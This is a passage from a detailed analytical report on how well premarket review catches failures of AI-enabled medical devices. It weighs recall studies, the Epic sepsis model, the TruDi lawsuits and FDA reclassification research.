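Lin and colleagues also searched in November 2024 and found 40 recalled devices among the 691 that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. For both their count and Lee's to be right, 20 of the 259 newer devices on Lee's list would already have been recalled. That is 7.7%, compared with a 3.4% chance of recall within a year based on Lee's figures. The groups probably matched recalls to devices differently. One recall can cover several versions of a product, each with its own clearance number, so a researcher who misses some of those versions will count fewer devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told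 Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" Lee's numbers.

The number of recalls depends even more on method than the number of devices does. Lee's group counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault in three versions of a program could count three times. In Lin's data, six of the 40 recalled devices accounted for 67 of the 113 recalls, and one radiation treatment product had 27. The 2.8 and 1.39 figures avoid this problem because both are based on whether a device had any recall.

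### Machines and programs

Before adjustment, the two studies agree. In Ren's data, the odds of recall were 3.1 times as high for devices without a reported study, counting both devices with no information about a study and devices reported to have none. Lee's adjusted figure is 2.8. The estimates differ mainly because the two studies adjusted for different factors.

The most important difference is whether the product includes hardware. Among products that combined software with a machine, 12.1% had a recall (29 of 239), compared with 2.1% of stand-alone programs (14 of 664). In Ren's model, the combined products had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Machines can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a lock that stopped a scanner from working and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head.

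A company that adds an AI feature to a scanner has less reason to run a clinical study than one that sells only tumor-finding software. Machines are recalled more often than software, so if they are more common among the devices without studies, those devices will have more recalls even if studies don't prevent any. For hardware alone to explain the raw gap in recalls, machines would have to make up about 57% of the devices with no study and only about 5% of those with one. That split seems unlikely, so hardware probably explains much of the gap but not all of it. Lee's group adjusted for medical specialty but not for hardware.

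Lee's group also adjusted only roughly for time on the market, by separating devices cleared since 2020 from older ones, so a device cleared in early 2020 counts as the same age as one cleared in mid-2024. Newer devices have had less time to be recalled, and their summaries tend to report more evidence on performance, so some of the apparent benefit of validation may come from the devices being newer. Ren's model avoids this problem because it measures time to recall directly.

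On the other hand, some weaknesses in Ren's model could make 1.39 an underestimate of validation's effect. The model assumes from the start that most features have little effect, which pulls weak estimates towards 1. It also adjusts for what happened to each device after release, including adverse event reports. Suppose a poorly tested program often misreads scans, hospitals report the errors, and the maker recalls it. Adjusting for the reports would then remove some of the effect of poor testing from the estimate.

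In Windecker's data, devices with prospective studies were recalled more often than devices tested on stored records. We would expect the opposite if better tests prevented failures. Four of the 53 devices that had a randomized trial or another prospective study were recalled, compared with one of the 193 tested on stored records. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. Makers probably ran prospective studies for their riskier products, so risk confounds this comparison, as it did the one between PMA and 510(k).

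Lee's largest effect, the 5.9 for public companies, has a similar problem. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told Healthcare Brew that pressure from investors for new AI clearances every year may have contributed to the recalls. That is possible, but large listed companies such as Siemens also make scanners, sell far more units and employ people to look for faults. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices and had 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. Healthcare Brew mistakenly presented the 92% and the 53% as the recall rates for public and private companies' devices.

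### The early recalls

Lee's most widely repeated figure is that 43.4% of recalls (79 of 182) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This compares how early recalls came, so it doesn't mean that AI devices were twice as likely to be recalled, although Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described it as "about twice the recall rate".

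The difference matters because the share of recalls that come in the first year depends on how long researchers follow the devices. Suppose 2% of devices have their first recall in each year on the market. Researchers who follow them for two years will find that about half of the recalls came in the first year, while those who follow them for ten years will find that about a tenth did. The risk is the same, but the shorter study ends before the later recalls happen. About 27% of Lee's devices had reached the market in the 16 months before the search. Every device in the comparison sample, which came from Dubin and colleagues, had been on sale for at least two years, and some for twelve.

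Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reported that devices without validation were "almost twice as likely to be recalled". That seems to come from another of Lee's figures, the average number of recalls among devices recalled at least once, which was 3.4 for those without reported validation and 1.9 for those tested on stored data. The estimate for having any recall was higher, at 2.8.

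Allowing for the devices' different ages, Lee's group calculated that the chance of a recall was 3.4% within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the second and third, and about 0.9% a year in the fourth and fifth. So AI recalls do tend to come early, and not only because the devices are new.

It is harder to say whether AI recalls come earlier than other recalls. Dubin and colleagues don't state what share of recalls came in the first year, but if Lee's comparison is right, it was about 22%. In Dubin's data, 10.7% of devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall, which would mean about 2.3% were recalled in their first year. In radiology, where 16.1% of devices had a recall, the same calculation gives about 3.5%, almost exactly the AI figure. This is only a rough check, since it applies a share of recalls to a count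 of devices. But about three quarters of AI devices are radiology products, and on this evidence they are recalled in their first year about as often as other radiology products.

### Do AI devices have more recalls than others?

Taken at face value, AI devices have fewer recalls than other devices, but they have also had less time to collect them.

| Group | Devices with any recall | Time on the market | Estimate allowing for time |
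|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices (Lee) | 6.3% | From a few months to decades | 8.2% within five years |
| All 510(k) devices (Dubin) | 10.7% | 2 to 12 years | 12.6% within nine years |
| Radiology devices (Dubin) | 16.1% | 2 to 12 years | |

In a newer count, Dhawan and colleagues found a recall rate of 11.4% among 45,182 devices from outside plastic surgery that were cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023. If AI devices kept having first recalls at the same rate as in their fourth and fifth years, about 11.5% would have been recalled by year nine. That would be slightly below Dubin's 12.6% for all 510(k) devices and well below the rate in radiology.

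This doesn't establish that AI devices are safer. Most of them are stand-alone programs with no parts to break, while the radiology category includes many machines. Companies can also change software without calling the change a recall, and Lee's group could not count those updates. Hospitals may also find such updates harder to notice than a scanner repair.

### What the recalls were for

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) classifies 162 recalls among 878 AI devices by root cause. Software caused 46% of these recalls, compared with 9% of the 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. Faulty materials or components caused 1%, compared with 11% for other devices. Companies were still investigating the cause of 23% of the AI recalls and 9% of the others.

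These are shares of recalls, so they don't show that AI software fails more often than other software. A product made only of code can't be recalled for a contaminated batch, so software problems are bound to cause a larger share of its recalls. Chen's group also compared AI devices with other software-related devices, where software caused 39% of recalls. But they chose those comparison devices partly by searching recall records for the word "software", which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

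"Software design", the largest category at 42%, covers ordinary bugs as well as models that misread scans. Lin and colleagues attribute 75% of their 113 recalls to software, and most of their examples are bugs. One program could bring up another patient's scan during a comparison, some flipped images, and others were slow to start. Lee's group classed 109 of its 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, which sound more like AI failures. But the same recall might count as a bug in one study and a diagnostic error in another, because a bug such as a flipped image can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

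Ren's group concluded instead that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls". Their evidence is that 12 of the 43 recalled devices had adverse event reports or European safety notices that mentioned a problem with how people used the device, while 11 had reports or notices about software. A difference of one device is too small to rank the causes, and a complaint about a device may not be the reason for its recall.

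Lin and colleagues give one example for each of 40 recalled devices, and only one plainly describes a program with low sensitivity, meaning it missed too many patients with the condition. Clinical validation is best at catching that kind of fault. A test on 300 stored scans would probably not reveal that a program sometimes opens the wrong patient's file. If most AI recalls are over bugs like that, validation can't have prevented many of them, and validated devices may be recalled less often because more careful companies make them.

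Few recalls are for low sensitivity, perhaps because few AI devices have this problem, or because missed tumors often go unnoticed. Recalls may therefore leave out many of the failures that clinical validation is meant to prevent. If so, even a well-designed study of recalls would underestimate how much validation helps.

### Reports of harm

Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports, covering 36 of the 691 devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Devices with a report were far more likely to have been recalled (14 of 36, compared with 26 of the other 655). Some reports may have been early signs of the problems that led to recalls, but a recall can also prompt people to file reports.

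It is often unclear whether AI contributed to a reported event. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI, while another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. An earlier study of 266 reports, described in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, found that 82% involved problems with getting the AI the data it needed, and 11% involved faults in the device, including its algorithms. Sixteen percent of the events harmed a patient. Human factors played a larger part in these events than in the rest, which suggests that testing a program without its users would miss some of the harm.

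### What a sound test would need

The most obvious gap is usage, since neither the FDA's recall records nor MAUDE shows how many scans or patients each device has handled. Dubin and colleagues point out that people are more likely to find problems in devices they use more, and that researchers can't readily adjust for this. If validated programs sell better, users will have more chances to find their faults, and a comparison of recalls will be biased against those programs.

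According to Reuters, a unit of Johnson & Johnson added AI to a navigation system for sinus surgery in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The number of reports rose afterwards, but without knowing how many operations used the system in each period, it's unclear how much of the rise came from the AI and how much from wider use.

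Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, found no estimate of AI-related harm in medicine that accounts for the number of exposures, meaning the times a system could have affected a patient. They propose tracking harms and near misses per exposure. They also cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. A study would have to record which version each hospital was using, because a trial of the first version becomes less informative about later ones.

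A sound test would also need an outcome more common than a recall. If clinical validation cut the share of stand-alone programs with a recall from 4% to 2%, a study would need about 1,100 programs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Windecker's list had only 664 stand-alone programs. Measuring accuracy in use takes much less data. Researchers need about 200 stroke patients per program to tell one that catches 90% of strokes from one that catches 80%. With a registry that pooled results across hospitals, they could measure many programs for the same task and see whether those with larger or better premarket studies did better in practice. Limiting the comparison to one task, and to software without hardware, would also remove much of the confounding in the recall studies.

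A program's accuracy affects patients' health only indirectly, since doctors can correct its mistakes or be misled by them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's advice did not significantly protect them.

Poor results in an early review also don't always lead to worse outcomes for patients. In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers judged that a large language model, an AI system that produces text, had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). In 67 of those visits, the recommendation ended up in the final notes. But in a later randomized trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days about as often with the system as without it, and the researchers attributed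 no serious adverse events to it. The trial had a known number of patients, a comparison group and an outcome that mattered to patients, and the recall studies have none of these. A trial of a program that looks for cancer would need to follow patients for years instead of two weeks.

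## Which AI failures could review have caught?

Recall counts rarely show how a fault arose or when someone could first have noticed it, but researchers and reporters have traced both for a few failures of medical AI. Some faults were present at release, and a test on outside data would have exposed them. Others come from how doctors use a program that works as designed, or appear only later, when patients or equipment change.

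### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and it is hard to recognize early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

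Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers excluded scores generated after a clinician had already acted, because a warning would no longer help. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

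Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays. At a cutoff within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of those cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

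Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low cutoff, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune the model first. A higher cutoff would produce fewer false alarms but miss more than two-thirds of the cases. Changing the cutoff also can't improve the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC takes every possible cutoff into account.

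Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have flagged 183 patients, about 7% of the sepsis cases, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. To reach them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 6,900 hospital stays, or 38 stays for each of these patients. A hospital might accept that workload for such a deadly disease, but it would need to know the figure before deciding.

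The gap between the two AUCs came mostly from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as an input, it could score well by picking out patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

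Anyone with another hospital's records could have found this fault before release, without putting a patient at risk. A test on 1,000 stays, about 70 of them with sepsis, would have put the AUC between roughly 0.56 and 0.70, below Epic's entire range. Michigan had that many stays about every eight days. But a reviewer who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis would have passed the model, however long the review took, so the test needed a definition chosen by someone other than Epic.

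Testing at one outside hospital might not have been enough, because a regulator who happened to pick a favorable hospital would have confirmed Epic's claim. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs for Epic's first sepsis model from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

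An outside test also can't force anyone to stop using a product. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first model.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version did better than the first at every site and on every measure.

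| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no reliable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The excluded patients developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before staff had the blood count the model needs. The other figures therefore overstate the model's usefulness, especially at Michigan. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

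The cutoffs differ so much that no central reviewer could choose one that works for every hospital. At Michigan, Emory's cutoff of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases. Each hospital needs its own short test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. From March to August 2024, the group ran the model on 198,494 visits and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.

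The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. At a cutoff that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it caught 82% of cases under the definition used to train it, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The hospitals learned this before the model could distract any nurses. If the model saves lives, some patients missed that benefit during those months, but we don't yet know how many because neither study measured whether it reduces deaths.

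### TruDi and the Reuters investigation

The TruDi Navigation System, unlike Epic's first model, is an FDA-authorized device. It shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, and Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. Reuters found that the FDA had since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and that at least ten people had been injured by November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

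Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. In one suit, the patient's lawyers say the product was arguably safer before the company added AI. In the suit over a 2023 operation, lawyers also allege that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material secret. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

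Integra is right that the reports can't establish a cause. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which the system already tracked before 2021. The cause could be the AI, the older tracking, the way staff set up the equipment, or something unrelated to TruDi.

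A longer trial before sale would probably not have settled the matter, because a few hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare complication. Errors in position are much easier to study, because engineers can measure them with every use of the system. They could have placed instruments at known points in a model skull and compared how accurately the old and new software located them before treating any patient. If the 80% allegation is true, the company already knew about the weakness, and a reviewer needed only to ask for the figure and reject it as too low.

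A staged release would have helped catch any failures the bench tests missed. Acclarent could have given the new software to some hospitals while others kept the old version, and counted operations and errors in both groups. That comparison would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of wider use, which isn't possible with the FDA's reports.

Other cases in the investigation are easier to check. One report alleges that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labels fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It doesn't mention harm to any patient, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, says the report doesn't indicate a safety issue. Specialists could settle the allegation by labeling a few hundred stored scans and comparing their labels with the program's, and they could have done the same before release.

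At least 16 reports allege that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but didn't fully explain each case. An independent cardiologist with access to the recordings could check Medtronic's count, which would be more informative than many more reports.

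How much a review can find also depends on who does it. Former FDA staff told Reuters that scientists in one unit tried to "break" the AI models in devices, testing them in varied clinical situations and checking whether they got worse over time. About 15 of the unit's 40 AI scientists left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and the workload of some device reviewers nearly doubled. The US health department says its standards are as rigorous as before. But if former staff are right that overloaded reviewers miss more, devices could wait longer for approval and still get a weaker review.

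### Doctors who expect too much of a tool

Some hospitals use software that looks for a blocked artery on brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. The FDA warned in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) that doctors might not realize the software is only for setting priorities. A scan without an alert can still show a blockage. The FDA said that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death, though it did not report any such cases.

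Suppose 100 patients have a blockage and the software flags 90 of them. Used as intended, it gets those 90 seen sooner, and a radiologist reads the other 10 scans in the usual order. If doctors assume that a scan without an alert shows no blockage, those 10 patients may go without treatment. The software is equally accurate either way, so testing its accuracy can't reveal this danger.

The danger is greater for some patients than others. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* describes an outside test in which one such program was good at finding blockages in certain large arteries but poor at finding them in some smaller branches. It could not look for blockages at the back of the brain. A doctor who relied on it for diagnosis would tend to miss the same kinds of stroke repeatedly.

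Review addressed this risk on paper, since the FDA had cleared these products only for triage. A longer study in which every doctor followed the instructions would not have revealed that others don't. But before release, the maker could have asked 20 doctors what it means when no alert appears. If a quarter of doctors misunderstand this, the chance that at least one of the 20 would have answered wrongly is over 99%. After release, training and a short reminder on scans without an alert would address the mistake. Hospitals could also check whether doctors start to read those scans later or less carefully.

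### Faults that come later

No test in 2018 could have included patients with COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as the pandemic arrived. From three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

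Cancelled operations left the hospitals with sicker patients on average, which explains part of the change but not the rise in the total number of alerts. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy. Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. The useful check here was the ability to notice the change and switch the alerts off, which took Michigan between three and four weeks.

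Software that detects bleeding in the brain is a clearer example of lost accuracy. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* pools many studies and finds that commercial programs' sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation. That implies a drop from about 95% to 87%, so the programs missed roughly 13% of bleeds instead of 5%. The two figures come from different studies, so part of the gap may reflect different patients. Either way, a hospital wouldn't have to wait years to see such a drop, because checking the program against about 70 confirmed bleeds would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

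A silent trial of Google's breast-screening AI in London caught a shift in the program's performance before it affected anyone. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested the program on 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016, with good results (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They used the 2016 data to set the score at which it would recommend calling a woman back for more tests. When they ran it on new mammograms in 2023, it recommended recalling about 440 of the first 3,678 women, while the first human reader recommended recalling about 175.

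The program still ranked mammograms as accurately as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but the cutoff no longer suited the images and patients. The researchers raised it after about two weeks. Testing another 100,000 mammograms from 2016 would not have revealed the problem, but breaking down the older results by scanner might have warned the team. In those results, the program had recommended recalling 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. Hospitals keep replacing scanners after an AI is released, and its maker often has no control over this (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*).

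Some later faults have nothing to do with accuracy. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found that two of the Mayo Clinic's own imaging programs had stopped running. One, which maps nerve pathways, stopped because staff had changed the label on the scans it was supposed to receive. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, lost its connection when the computer systems changed. Neither program gave a wrong answer, so doctors had no error to report. The team noticed because a weekly email listing how often each program had run showed that both had dropped to zero.

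### The failures that review stopped

Case studies like these are biased against review, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears but not of those it turns away. Suppose companies submit 20 programs with serious faults and reviewers stop 15 of them. The public later learns of failures in the five that passed. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that review catches nothing, even though it caught three-quarters of the faulty programs.

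The evidence on refusals shows that the FDA stops some products, but not how much harm this prevents. The 15% of 510(k) devices that the FDA did not find substantially equivalent in 2015 presumably include withdrawn submissions as well as refusals. For AI, the best evidence is still the holds that the FDA described to Harrison.ai. The agency could show whether those holds caught inaccurate programs by publishing each program's accuracy as first submitted, without the makers' names.

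Epic's first sepsis model avoids this bias because the FDA never screened it, but it became notorious only because Michigan had the records and staff to test it. Many hospitals don't run such tests, so similar weaknesses in Epic's other models may go unnoticed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's prediction tools, including ones for deterioration and unplanned readmission, and finds that they did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

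## What happened when the rules were loosened or tightened

Case studies leave out most of the products that reviewers stopped, and comparisons between review routes mix up the effect of review with the danger of the product. Studying a rule change avoids much of this problem, because researchers can follow the same kind of product under both sets of rules. A difference-in-differences study measures the change in an outcome, such as injuries, among products whose rules changed, and subtracts the change over the same years among similar products whose rules stayed the same. The result is the effect of the new rules, provided that the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

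### Moving devices to a lower class

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, applied this method to reclassification in *Regulating the Innovators* (2025). He studied 12 cases in which the FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II, which usually lets makers use 510(k) instead of PMA. These covered products such as daily-wear soft contact lenses. He also studied moves from Class II to Class I, which usually let makers sell without any premarket review. Most of the moves to Class I came in two batches, in 1996 and 1998, and covered products such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing.

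Rogers left out Class III reclassifications that companies had petitioned for, because a company may petition when it has a new product ready. The FDA's own reclassifications were slow, and their timing was hard to predict. Reclassifying contact lenses took about ten years because the evidence for it was in manufacturers' confidential applications. A sudden improvement in the lenses is therefore unlikely to explain both the reclassification and what followed it.

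He compared the reclassified device types with three other groups: types with similar figures before the change, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later. The table gives his estimates for reports of hospitalizations and deaths, per device type per year. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Move and outcome | Yearly reports before the move | Change against types with similar figures | Change against types for similar conditions | Change against types reclassified later |
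|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II, hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| Class III to II, deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| Class II to I, hospitalizations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| Class II to I, deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Rogers concludes that moving devices from Class III to Class II had no consistent effect on adverse events, though hospitalizations may have risen. That possible rise deserves more weight than Rogers gives it. The three estimates of the rise are nearly the same size, and two fall short of statistical significance only because their margins of error are wider. An increase of about three reports a year would also be large for a device type that used to have one every four years.

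But these devices also became much more common. Makers had been submitting about one new device a year in each type, and after the move they submitted about four. More patients were probably using the products, which may explain some of the extra injuries. Rogers could match only three of the 12 types to insurance claims that count procedures, too few to calculate injuries per use, so it is unclear whether the risk to each patient rose.

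Moving devices from Class II to Class I, by contrast, seems to have reduced harm. Hospitalizations fell 61% to 71% below the level predicted from the comparison groups. Deaths fell 40% to 70% below it, though that estimate is less certain. Rogers had procedure counts for 15 of these device types, and the fall was at least as large after he adjusted for how often the devices were used.

The number of new firms filing patents for these devices also rose by 72%, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Rogers reports a 32% fall in price, but his estimate of −0.32 is on a logarithmic scale, so it means a fall of about 27%. The estimated fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures. Even so, these results appear to contradict the case for premarket review, because the devices became safer and the procedures cheaper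 after the FDA stopped checking the devices.

### Why less review might make devices safer

Rogers offers two explanations, which could both be true. One is the threat of lawsuits, and people who want less review hope this threat will replace it. In the early 1990s, courts often dismissed injury claims over devices that had been through 510(k), on the grounds that the maker had complied with federal rules. A maker whose device moved to Class I lost that defense, so it had more reason to prevent injuries.

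The gains were larger among firms with enough assets to pay damages, which fits this explanation. Among the largest firms, the chance of filing at least one patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150%. Small firms responded less and had a smaller fall in serious events.

Rogers also studied a case in which the FDA dropped review without changing device makers' liability. In 2015 the agency exempted more than 200 Class II device types from 510(k) review. By then most makers of these devices had little protection from lawsuits to lose, because the Supreme Court had weakened it in the 1996 Lohr case. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalizations, life-threatening events or deaths, and recalls hardly changed for up to eight years. He takes this as evidence that the gains of the 1990s came from liability, not from cheaper entry or more competition.

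The Lohr ruling also makes the liability explanation harder to accept for the earlier moves. The ruling came in 1996, the year of the first batch, so by the second batch in 1998, makers of most Class II devices had already lost much of their protection from lawsuits, whether or not the FDA exempted their devices. Exemption could still have removed the remaining protection, but that seems unlikely to have cut hospitalizations by more than half.

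His other explanation is that older types of device are better understood. Engineers don't yet know all the ways a new kind of device can fail, and premarket testing helps find them. After several decades, standards describe the known failures and most makers know how to avoid them, so a review adds delay and cost but little information. Rogers found that safety improved more after reclassification for older types of device than for newer ones.

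### The reports that began in 1996

Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, suggested in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, written about an earlier version of the paper, that the fall in injuries may reflect changes in reporting. The adverse event database began to include hospitals' reports in 1991, reports from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and manufacturers' reports only in 1996, just as the FDA was exempting a large number of Class II devices. Manufacturers now file nearly all reports, so the figures from before the exemptions leave out the main source of the later figures.

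The table's fall of 1.77 hospitalizations a year must be relative to a comparison group whose reports rose, because the exempted types started at only 0.14 a year. Rogers's percentages imply that reports about the exempted types rose from 0.14 to roughly one a year, when the matched comparison types suggest they should have reached 2.5 to 2.9. Reports about the exempted types therefore increased less than expected, during years when reports were increasing almost everywhere.

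A smaller increase could still mean safer devices, but it could also reflect how the FDA chose which devices to exempt. For example, two types of device might each have had no reports before 1996, when the database held few reports of any kind. If the FDA exempted one because it judged it safe enough, and kept the other under review because its staff knew of problems, a researcher matching on past reports would treat the two as comparable. Once manufacturers' reports arrived, the second type would show more injuries, and the exemption would seem to have improved safety. Fiedler asked why the FDA had classified these devices differently from their supposed matches.

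He proposed that Rogers limit the analysis to kinds of report that the database had covered consistently, and the December 2025 version includes such a check. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell after the moves, and manufacturers' reports alone show a similar pattern with more uncertainty. Rogers also examined recalls, which don't depend on the adverse event database. About seven years after the moves, recalls of the exempted types began to fall below those of the matched types, eventually by about half. However, the recall data start in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the moves.

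These checks make it less likely that the whole effect comes from the database, but they don't give much confidence in its size. In slides for the earlier version, Rogers estimated that severe adverse events fell by 25%. That figure covers a wider set of events than hospitalizations, but the difference suggests that the result depends a good deal on which outcomes and comparison types he chose.

The 2015 exemptions are informative because the database had by then covered manufacturers for nearly two decades. Rogers reads the lack of improvement as support for his liability explanation, but it fits Fiedler's equally well, since a gain caused by widening the database should also disappear once the widening ended. Rogers detected no harm from dropping 510(k) for these products. This finding matters most for premarket review, and it holds whatever the reason injuries seemed to fall in the 1990s.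 It does depend on the FDA having picked sensible products to exempt, as it chose types that it already considered low risk.

### Devices that reached Europe first

Evidence for stricter review comes mostly from comparing Europe with the United States. Until recently, a company could sell a high-risk device in Europe once a notified body, a private organization that certifies products, agreed that it was safe and worked as intended. The FDA also wanted evidence of effectiveness, which often meant a large trial. Both sets of rules applied at the same time to much the same industry, so researchers can compare devices without waiting for either law to change.

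Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, regulators had recorded safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjusting for time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, the hazard ratio for devices approved first in Europe, compared with those approved first in the US, was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

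This comparison is probably biased in favor of the Europe-first devices. All 309 devices had European approval, so the 77 that started in the US were on sale in both markets, where two sets of regulators could record problems. Of the 232 that started in Europe, 103 never reached the US and could have had alerts only in Europe. The Europe-first devices still had about twice the rate.

Companies choose where to launch, which could explain the gap in two ways. A company with weak evidence has reason to start where regulators require less. If that caused the gap, stricter review was working, because American patients got these devices later or not at all. But a company might also start in Europe because its device was unusually novel and the FDA would have wanted a long trial. Such devices would have more problems wherever they launched. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for medical field, but this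 may not fully account for novelty, since a field such as heart devices includes both simple catheters and artificial valves.

Across both groups, the researchers classed 75 devices as major innovations. Companies had published the main trial results for only 37 of them, so doctors could not look up how well the other 38 had worked.

### How long to test a stent

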